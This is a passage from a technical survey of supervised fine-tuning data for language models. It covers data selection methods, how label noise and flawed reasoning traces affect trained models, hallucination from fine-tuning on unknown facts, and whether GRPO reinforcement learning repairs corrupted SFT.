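The numerator is the answer's perplexity given the prompt, and the denominator is its perplexity without it. In the capital-of-France example, the average loss with the prompt was 0.64. If the loss without the prompt is 1.60, the perplexities are 1.90 and 4.95, and the IFD is 0.38, so the prompt helps a lot. A score near 1 means the prompt barely helps.

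To apply the method, a developer trains the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples, then scores the whole pool and keeps the examples with the highest IFD. But an answer to some other question would also score near 1, so the developer can't use the score to tell a hard example from a mismatched one.

Ranking a pool of examples by score alone could select many near-copies of the same excellent example. Deita, a method from 2023, avoids this by selecting for diversity as well as quality. Its developers had ChatGPT rate sample prompts for complexity and sample answers for quality, then trained two smaller models to imitate those ratings. The method ranks the pool by both scores, then works down the ranking and skips any example too similar to one already chosen. *MADS* (2026) describes a related method, MoDS, that also checks whether the model can already answer the prompt.

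**Similarity to target tasks.** RDS+ needs a few sample questions and answers from each task the model is meant for, called queries. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, developed it as follows:

1. Run every example and every query through a language model, and take the model's internal representation $h_i$ of each token from its last layer.
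2. Average these over the $L$ tokens of the text, giving token $i$ the weight $w_i = i/\sum_{j=1}^{L} j$. Later tokens count more because their representations reflect more of the text.
3. Compare each example with each query by cosine similarity, which is highest when the two averages point in the same direction.
4. Go around the queries in turn, each time adding the most similar example not yet chosen, until the set is large enough.

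When there are several target tasks, the procedure also takes turns between tasks, because similarities are higher for some tasks than for others. Mathematics examples, for instance, resemble their queries more closely than chat examples do, so ranking by average similarity would fill the set with mathematics. In the team's test, taking turns gave an average score of 50.9, against 47.9 for ranking by average similarity.

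### Choosing the longest answers

Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They tuned Llama-2-7B on those examples and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of models tuned on other data.

| Compared with a model tuned on | Longest 1,000 preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
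| the 1,000 Alpaca examples GPT-3.5 graded highest | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| all 52,000 Alpaca examples | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest examples a grade of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have thrown them out.

Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, which could explain these results. Zhao and colleagues reply that their model's answers averaged 225 tokens, about the same as the 212 of the model tuned on LIMA. That is a fair defence of the LIMA comparison, but not of the other two, where the rival models' answers averaged 100 and 86 tokens. They also tested forcing the answers to be shorter or longer, and report that length alone doesn't explain the preference. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, their model did about as well as or better than the models tuned on LIMA and AlpaGasus.

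The advantage of training on the longest examples was less consistent with other models and datasets. With the larger Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned model to the one tuned on Alpaca's longest examples, by 44.3% to 36.2%. On Evol-Instruct, a dataset with better answers than Alpaca's, the longest examples worked about as well as those GPT-3.5 graded highest. Selecting for length helps less when a dataset's answers are already detailed. Alpaca's average only about 50 tokens, so choosing long ones removes many that barely explain anything.

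### Beating the whole set with a tenth of it

Han and Huang report one of the clearest recent results in favor of selection. They put each candidate example into the prompt as a demonstration and measured how far it lowered the IFD of related examples. They ranked the candidates by this measure and took the best, skipping near-duplicates, until they had 10% of the pool. They did this with two pools, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 and WizardLM, which has about 70,000 examples.

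Training Llama-3.1-8B on the selected tenth of the Alpaca pool instead of the full pool raised its GSM8K score from 47.5 to 55.2 and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 53.0 to 59.0. Scores on most other tests also improved. With the WizardLM pool, however, the full pool gave better GSM8K scores than the selected tenth on both base models tested.

They also checked whether the hardest examples were the most useful demonstrations. The top tenth by difficulty (IFD) and the top tenth by usefulness shared 10.1% of their examples in one pool and 14.4% in the other. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%, so difficulty is a very weak predictor of usefulness at the top of the rankings.

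But their main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen tenth of the data. The four rival selection methods they tested also beat the full set in the judge's pairwise comparisons, even though these methods rank examples in quite different ways. Perhaps they all find good data, or perhaps training on less of these pools helps by itself, in which case a random tenth might have done nearly as well.

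### Random choice on large pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six selection methods with random sampling on two large pools. The pools were OpenHermes, which has a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers also drew five random sets of that size. The table gives average scores over tests of reasoning, code, knowledge and following instructions.

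| Training data | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama3-8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| Five random sets | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Best of six methods | 59.6 | 53.5 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Worst of six methods | 54.0 | 47.6 | 53.8 | 51.2 |

The best method in each column was at most about a point above the best random set, and no method was best in all four. Several did worse than every random set. No method was reliably better than random in the team's significance tests, but these tests compared a handful of scores from very different benchmarks, so they could easily have missed a small gain.

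The paper's subtitle, "Random Selection is Almost All You Need", is about how to choose 10,000 examples, not whether 10,000 are enough. Training on the whole pool beat training on any random set in all four columns, by more than three points for Llama3 on OpenHermes.

Xia and colleagues also tried a version of the length rule that grouped similar examples and took the longest from each group. This gave Llama3 scores of 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, better than any of the six methods, but it didn't help Qwen2. Most methods did better with WildChat, even though its conversations are messier. Xia and colleagues suggested length as the reason, since WildChat's examples average 1,142 tokens against 354 in OpenHermes. Consistent style is another possible reason, because ChatGPT wrote all of WildChat's answers, while those in OpenHermes come from many sources.

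Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found similar results across different datasets, sizes and tests. Selection methods often did not consistently beat random choice, and choosing the data could cost more than training on all of it.

### Selection at the scale developers use

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues tested whether any selection method still works on pools as large as those behind real models. They built a pool of 5.8 million examples by restoring the data that had been left out of the SFT set for Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. For the first two columns below, they chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each of seven tests. For the last column, they chose one set for all seven.

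| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and perplexity did worse than random selection, and worse still with a larger pool. RDS+ improved with the larger pool. Training on the 326,000 examples it selected, about 6% of the pool, gave almost exactly the same score as training on the whole pool, and training on more than a million gave a higher score. RDS+ also beat the 326,000 examples that people had chosen for Tülu 2, which scored 49.5.

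The advantage was smaller on the pool behind Tülu 3. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 of 4.8 million examples, matching the size of the official set. Selection with RDS+ scored 76.1, compared with about 74.7 for random selection and 73.3 for the official set. The official set was also meant to serve purposes that these seven tests don't measure, such as safety.

RDS+ had an advantage over random choice and IFD because its queries came from the same sources as the test questions. When the team replaced them with queries from Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult user requests, the score barely fell on the Tülu 2 pool, from 50.9 to 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below random choice. RDS+ is therefore a good way to find data for tasks the developer can specify, but it is risky if the queries don't represent what the model will have to do.

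### Why the studies disagree

Pool size accounts for part of the disagreement. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5%, while choosing them from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.17%. A method's flaws matter more as the selection gets narrower. A score that slightly favours odd or very short texts does little harm at the top 5% but may select almost nothing else at the top 0.17%. Xia and colleagues saw something like this in OpenHermes, where the instructions that IFD selected averaged only 42 tokens. When a method selects for similarity to a target, however, a larger pool contains closer matches.

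Pools also differ in how much bad data they contain. Alpaca has many thin or wrong answers, so almost any sensible filter improves it. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports its largest gains on noisy pools. On one of these, Llama3-8B scored 4.89 points higher when trained on 10,000 selected examples than on the full pool. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), 70,000 examples selected from a pool of two million beat the full pool by only 0.71 points. RDS+ scored 0.65 points below the full pool in the same test, so its success on the Tülu pools doesn't extend to every pool.

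Compute changes the comparison too. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, because training also has to work out how to change the weights. For a model with $N$ parameters, a pool of $P$ examples, $D$ selected examples, $L$ tokens per example and $E$ epochs, the total cost is roughly

$$C = 2NLP + 6NLED$$

The first term is the compute needed to score the pool, and the second is the compute needed for training. With two epochs, selecting 10,000 examples from 5.8 million takes as much compute as training on nearly a million random ones. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth its extra compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. A developer can reduce the compute by scoring with a smaller model or reusing the scores. In their tests, selecting with a model of 1.5 billion parameters instead of seven billion lowered the average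 across eight trained models only from 63.0 to 61.9.

Whether IFD beats balanced random choice depends heavily on the test. IFD tends to select ChatGPT conversations, which teach a model to write full, chatty answers. In the 326,000-example comparison, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, against 43.2 for balanced random choice. On SQuAD, which compares short answers word for word with a reference, it scored 17.0 against 87.9. Without SQuAD, IFD trails random choice by about 2 points instead of about 12.

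Han and Huang's results show how length can affect a judge's verdict. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports a plain win rate and one adjusted for answer length. Training on their selected tenth of the data beat training on the full set in all four combinations of pool and base model on the plain win rate, but in only two on the adjusted rate. One of the two losses may be due to a clerical error, because the full-set scores are identical for two different base models.

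A recent result favouring selection raises the same concern. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, chose 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples by combining Deita's quality score with coverage of as many different concepts as possible. Their set beat both random choice and the full set on three sizes of Qwen3 model. But half of the final average comes from subjectively graded tests, where the method's lead over other selection methods was also largest. The team found that Deita's quality score favours short examples, so they added length quotas. These can give longer conversations a larger share of the set, which judges may reward. The result is still good evidence that a well-chosen twentieth of Tülu 3 can produce a good chat model, but it is weaker evidence that the subset preserves every skill.

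### Better answers or more varied prompts?

Lambert advises putting completions first, and experiments that change only the answers support this. One used new traces for s1's questions. In another, Zhao and colleagues kept the prompts of their 1,000 longest examples but had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the answers. Llama-2-7B tuned on the rewritten answers won 61.0% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned model, up from 46.3% with the original answers. The rewriting instructions suggested adding bullet points and adjusting the level of detail, so some of that gain is probably in style.

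RDS+ also provides indirect evidence. When Ivison and colleagues selected data by comparing only the answers, the average score was 45.1, compared with 43.2 for only the prompts and 46.4 for both. The answer seems to be a better guide than the prompt to what a model learns from an example.

Variety matters most when a selection method or a lopsided pool has removed it. Xia and colleagues repeated four of their methods after grouping similar examples and choosing the best from each group. The method that picks the examples with the highest loss gained about five points on Llama3 and three on Qwen2. The other three changed less, and two got slightly worse on one model. Even with grouping, all four stayed below the average of the random sets. The team concluded that diversity matters more than quality, but they compared diversity with particular quality scores, which may be poor. The importance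 of diversity does explain why random choice is hard to beat, since a random sample keeps the variety of the original pool.

A random sample also keeps the pool's imbalances, and one source supplies 71% of the Tülu 2 pool. In the 326,000-example comparison, drawing equally from every source instead of at random from the whole pool raised the average from 44.5 to 47.5. The same change made no difference on the Tülu 3 pool.

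These results suggest covering every intended skill first and then improving the answers. The two goals overlap because different answers to one prompt can add variety. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in their mathematics data and found 138. Sets with eight answers per problem included more of the rare methods than sets with one. On questions outside mathematics, models tuned on the larger sets used those methods more often and solved more problems with them, even though the larger sets included wrong answers.

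## What do errors in the data do to the supervised model?

Hou and colleagues' larger mathematics sets included wrong answers, and the models trained on them still improved. The effect of errors depends largely on whether they are scattered or systematic. Scattered errors, such as typos, differ from one another, while systematic errors repeat, as when a teacher model gives the same wrong answer every time a question comes up.

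### Why the model copies the mixture

Suppose that a share $e$ of the completions for a prompt $x$ is bad. If good completions follow a distribution $g$ and bad ones a distribution $b$, the data follow the mixture

$$q(y\mid x) = (1-e)\,g(y\mid x) + e\,b(y\mid x)$$

Summed over the tokens of a completion, the expected SFT loss of a model $p$ is

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

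The first term, the entropy of the data, doesn't depend on the model. The second measures how far the model is from the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The best possible fit therefore produces bad completions exactly as often as they appear in the data.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model that samples from such a mixture can't outperform the best expert who supplied the data, but that it can if it favours its likelier answers. Software usually controls this with a temperature $\tau$, raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and near 0 the model almost always gives its likeliest answer.

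The table shows how often a perfectly fitted model would be right on two invented datasets.

| Answers in the data | Right at temperature 1 | Right at 0.5 | Right when taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% spread evenly over eight wrong answers | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% sharing one wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In the first dataset, each wrong answer has only 5% of the probability, so a low temperature works like a majority vote and removes the errors. In the second, the majority answer is wrong, so a low temperature makes errors more common.

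Zhang and colleagues tested the first case by training small models on chess games. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than any one player's choice. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which the team attributes to less diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for a model to surpass them in this way.

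### Wrong labels in practice

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit anything. Real datasets have only a few completions per prompt, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts, and it may memorise individual errors.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures how much this matters by corrupting either the completions or the prompts, training several models, and testing them on clean data, with each model always choosing the most likely next token. For sentiment, the corruption swapped "positive" and "negative". For question answering, it substituted a random answer, and for translation, an unrelated sentence. The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, word overlap for question answering, and BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference, for translation.

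| Task and model | Clean data | 40% wrong completions | 40% typos in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

With 40% of the sentiment labels swapped, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell almost to chance. A perfectly fitted model would have lost no accuracy, because the right label was still more likely than the wrong one, but a 60–40 majority is evidently too small for some real models. In translation, where the wrong completions have nothing in common, the score fell by only about two points.

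Question answering doesn't fit this pattern, because its wrong answers were also random but did a lot of damage. Those results are erratic, however. Llama-2 scored 52.2 with 30% wrong answers and 73.9 with 40%. The results for typos are clearer and show almost no effect, probably because the loss masks the prompt. This supports Lambert's advice to prioritize completions.

### Errors inside a reasoning trace

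A model can learn from long worked solutions even when they contain many local errors. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, tuned a model of 410 million parameters on 20,000 step-by-step additions. It learned to add perfectly even when they had corrupted 70% of the digits in every example, but it learned nothing when they had corrupted 90%.

The mixture argument explains the sudden collapse. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine, then at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the model can't learn from their frequency which one is right.

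Errors that spread did more harm, even at lower noise levels. Havrilla and Iyer introduced these errors during the calculation, so every later step built on a wrong number. Mistakes in real traces often spread this way, and *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) notes that early ones typically carry through to the end.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on realistic data in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long, correctly answered traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. This raised its average on four mathematics tests from 54.2 to 66.3. (The paper lists an average of 56.7 for the untuned model, but its four scores average 54.2.) Tuning on the same number of traces with wrong final answers gave 63.1. Replacing 70% of the digits in the traces with random ones gave 62.0,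 and replacing all of them gave 2.7.

The team then left the digits unchanged and shuffled the reasoning steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems' traces.

| Change | A third of steps | Two thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. Their results support this when the structure is heavily disturbed, but disturbing a third of the steps lowered scores no more than training on wrong answers or random digits did. The small differences are also unreliable, since about three quarters of the gap between training on right answers and training on wrong ones comes from three AIME24 problems.

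Heavy shuffling may do so much damage because every trace has the same flaw, so there is no majority of sound traces to learn from. After training on shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

The result also does not mean that correct content is unimportant. A trace with a wrong final answer may contain one slip after pages of sound work. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on traces by Gemma-2-27B. On grade-school mathematics, traces with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right ones, and both worked much better than correct solutions written by people, probably because of the fit between teacher and student. But on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must make an exact target number from a few given numbers,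 Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on those with wrong ones.

They also had the teacher write thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with traces with correct answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH500 when none of the training data was flawed, and 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as the flawed share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The untuned model scored 12%.

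These scores lie close to a straight line, as if the model reproduced flawed traces in proportion to their share of the training data. This happened even though the team always took the most likely token, which might have suppressed the errors when most traces were correct. One possible reason is that a single model wrote all the flawed traces following the same instruction, so their errors were probably similar.

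### True facts that lead to false statements

Some true training examples cause errors. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions with correct answers. They first asked the base model each question 170 times, in varied ways, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly.

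The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on test questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. By 50 epochs it had learned them all and forgotten other facts. Of the test questions that the base model reliably got right, a model tuned only on unknown facts answered 95.6% correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches the model to guess, as Gudibande and colleagues had warned.

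That study used a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When the training data contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% within two epochs and then fell by about 15 points, but it stayed high when the data contained only known facts. The extra passes that improve a skill can therefore damage factual recall.

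Another explanation is that new facts interfere with stored ones that resemble them. To test this, researchers taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the plausible names and by at most 4 with the codes. All the facts were equally new to the model, so a general habit of guessing can't explain the difference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

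A habit of guessing probably plays a part too. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote ordinary chat answers so that all, half or none of their factual claims were known to a base model. Each set included the same number of refusals. They tuned a copy of Qwen 3 4B on each set and asked each copy for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by evidence |
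|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Only the model trained entirely on known claims learned to refuse often, and training on half unknown claims did as much harm as training on all unknown claims. That model's accuracy is higher partly because it refuses to write about obscure people, as a cautious model should. The two explanations are compatible, since Kaplan and colleagues measured facts that a model lost, while this test mostly measures whether a model answers when it lacks the relevant facts.

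### Filtering out the errors

The most common filter for reasoning data checks the final answer. It removes traces with wrong answers, which often do little harm, but misses some worse errors in the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from each of two models and found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four from one model and two from the other. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model counted overlapping cases and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9, which happens to be correct.

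Other filters use the model's own loss. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes a family of methods that rely on networks learning clean patterns before they memorise errors. After a little training, an example with a high loss is more likely to be wrong, so these methods discard it. This should work for scattered errors, but it will miss systematic errors, which are easy to predict and so have a low loss. It may also discard correct answers that are difficult to predict. Selecting the examples with the highest perplexity, which did badly in tests by Ivison and colleagues, keeps mostly the same examples that these filters discard.

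Checking each label against a second source avoids some of these problems. One method, LAFT, has ChatGPT label each example, sorts the data into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups based on ChatGPT's agreement with the original label, and trains on each group differently. The check helps only if ChatGPT doesn't make the same error as the original label.

Neither approach is designed to find true facts that the model doesn't know. To find these, Becker and colleagues split each training answer into separate claims and have a stronger model write five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. If its answers don't support a claim consistently enough, the stronger model removes that claim from the training answer. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 36.0% with ordinary SFT to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims halved because the model refused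 252 of the 500 requests. The method is also too expensive for large datasets.

An easier option is to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model's wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of test questions, and its correct answers fell from 43% to 36%.

Changing the training method can help without removing any data. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalised later training for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and lost about 2 points on old ones instead of 15. LoRA is less certain to help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites evidence that LoRA resists wrong labels better than full training, but in the paper's own test on GPT-2 with 40% wrong labels,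 LoRA scored 73.9% and full training 75.5%.

### Which damage a benchmark would miss

The most harmful errors in these experiments were consistent wrong labels and reasoning that was broken or unsound throughout. At high rates, they lowered scores on ordinary accuracy tests by ten points or more, so a developer who compared the model with one trained on clean data would notice the drop.

Damage to factual recall is easier to overlook because a model's AlpacaEval score can rise even as its recall gets worse. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its AlpacaEval score rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. Its accuracy on a separate set of facts started at 82.0%, rose at first, and ended at 79.5%.

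Becker and colleagues' filter greatly changed how often the model made false claims about people, but the model's average on four general benchmarks fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. The score on TruthfulQA, one of the four, rose by about one point. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a model that avoids them can still invent details of an obscure person's life.

A solution with unsound steps also gets full marks on most mathematics tests if its final answer is right. Hidden traits that a teacher model passes on through harmless-looking examples are even harder to detect.

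## Can reinforcement learning repair errors in the supervised data?

SFT trains a model to copy the errors in its data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose an SFT dataset has taught a model that the capital of France is Lyon. Later reinforcement learning that rewards "Paris" could correct the error, as long as the model still sometimes answers "Paris".

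### One update with numbers

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the model. A checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

If the model answers "Paris" twice and "Lyon" six times, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's advantage, so "Paris" becomes more likely and "Lyon" less likely.

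| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a single success among eight attempts. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

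The advantage applies to the whole answer, so an unsound step that happens to lead to a right answer becomes more likely along with the rest. The update does not target behaviour that no reward measures. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which here is the model that learned the errors.

### The right answer has to turn up

The chance that a group contains a right answer follows the same formula as in rejection sampling. A right answer with probability 0.05 appears at least once in 16 samples 56% of the time. At probability 0.001, it appears only 1.6% of the time, so training would need about 60 passes over the prompt, on average, to get any signal from it.

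Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast GRPO works in a simplified model where each answer is either good or bad. If $a$ is the probability of a good answer, $\eta$ sets the size of the steps and the checker is perfect, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\left[a(1-a)\right]^{3/2}$$

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is fastest when the model is right half the time. It is about 12 times slower when the model is right 5% of the time, roughly 4,000 times slower at 0.1%, and stops if the model is never right. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can shift probability between ways of reasoning that a model already has, but can't create one that the model never samples.

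This is reassuring for most noise in SFT data. If 40% of the completions for a kind of problem are wrong, a model that copies the mixture is right 60% of the time, and nearly every group will contain both right and wrong answers. Repair is in doubt only when the SFT data has made the right answer very rare.

The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it overstates the limit. All prompts share one set of weights, so training on problems the model can solve may help it solve others. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, saw this when half of their training problems had wrong reference answers. Early in training, the model's accuracy against the true answers rose about as fast on those problems as on the others. An answer with a probability of 0.001 can therefore become more likely before the model has sampled it.

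A model that samples a right answer may only have guessed it, which can also make repair look easier than it is. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one about 99% of the time. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models recognise mock politeness, reports that a model scored 31.4 points higher with 16 attempts than with one, but only 4.2 points higher after a correction for guessing. Problems with numerical answers, like most of those below, are much harder to answer correctly by luck.

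### Wrong solutions first, right answers afterwards

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai tested repair directly. They gave the same reinforcement learning to models tuned on clean data and to others tuned on hundreds of damaged datasets, using GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a base model with one billion parameters.

They wanted errors that a model would really make. So they first ran GRPO on a lightly tuned copy, collected 601 wrong solutions and sorted them by hand. Six types of error covered 93.5% of the solutions:

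- a calculation error
- a number that comes from nowhere
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a missing step.

A program then inserted these errors into correct GSM8K solutions and recalculated the later steps so that each mistake carried through to the end. It could do this for 6,913 of the 7,473 training problems. The team varied the type of error, whether it came in the first or the last equation, and the share of damaged examples, from 10% to 100%. In some datasets both the working and the final answer were wrong, while in others only one was. Including one undamaged dataset, there were 361 configurations. Each model went through four epochs of SFT and then 40,000 steps of GRPO, with eight sampled answers per step.

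The main results are pass@2 scores, the share of test problems for which at least one of two answers is right.

| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| GSM8K solutions, all damaged (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| 8 correct three-line traces | – | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong three-line traces | – | 69.30% |

More damage to the data made the model worse after SFT but made almost no difference after GRPO. For any share of damaged examples, the average final score was within half a point of the score for clean data. The worst of the 360 configurations with damaged data finished 1.83 points below the clean-data score.

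One of those configurations scored 43.57 points below the clean one after SFT, so it got almost nothing right. If it did as badly on the training problems, each sample had about a 0.02% chance of being right, and at that rate the 320,000 samples in the GRPO run would have included only about 64 right answers. Yet this model recovered too. The datasets that did the most damage in SFT had correct working followed by a wrong final answer, so the worst model was probably trained on one of these. It may only have had to learn to copy its last result into the answer line, which it could learn from any problem and apply to all the others.

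The three-line traces in the table did not show how to solve GSM8K problems. Each contained a request for the sum of two random numbers, the sum written out between the reasoning markers, and a final answer. In the wrong version, the result was another random number, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Nearly all the models that started from sets of 8 to 256 such traces finished with higher scores than any of the 361 models trained on full solutions.

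Misra and colleagues explain this by saying that SFT teaches form and reinforcement learning teaches function. Their damaged solutions still had the right layout, which was enough for GRPO to build on. They suspect that full solutions did worse than the tiny traces because long training on one style of solution leaves the model exploring fewer alternatives. If so, the damaged models returned to a score that was well below what this model could reach.

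The importance of form also explains the poor result without SFT. The grading program accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker, which the untuned model often failed to produce properly. Given 32 attempts instead of two, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 80.1% of the problems at least once, less than ten percentage points behind the others. The model already had most of the ability, and a few examples of the format made it usable.

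The eight-point advantage of eight wrong traces over eight correct ones is harder to believe. The team reports no repeats with other random seeds, and with only eight examples the result may depend heavily on chance. The wrong traces also did better with 64 examples, but the safer conclusion is that it hardly matters whether the sums are right.

This strongly supports Lambert's claim that a model can recover from noise in its SFT data, but the conditions were favourable. The team tested one small model on one easy task. They changed the numbers in the solutions but left the layout intact, so the results don't cover other kinds of damage, such as shuffled steps.

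Most importantly, the GRPO stage used all 7,473 training problems with their correct answers. The model therefore retried every problem for which it had seen a damaged solution, and was rewarded for the right answer. A general assistant's SFT data includes writing, advice, factual questions and other tasks that its reinforcement learning may never cover. The experiment shows that a correct reward can repair errors on the problems it covers, but not how far the repair extends to other problems.

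### Random mistakes by the checker

Rewards are rarely as accurate as in that experiment. Checkers reject correct answers written in unexpected formats, tests miss bugs in faulty programs, and reference answers can be wrong.

The effect of random mistakes by the checker is fairly well understood. Rad and colleagues measure a checker by $J$, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that decides by coin toss. In their theoretical model, the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, the trained model still learns, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. When $J$ is zero the trained model drifts, and when $J$ is negative it gets worse.

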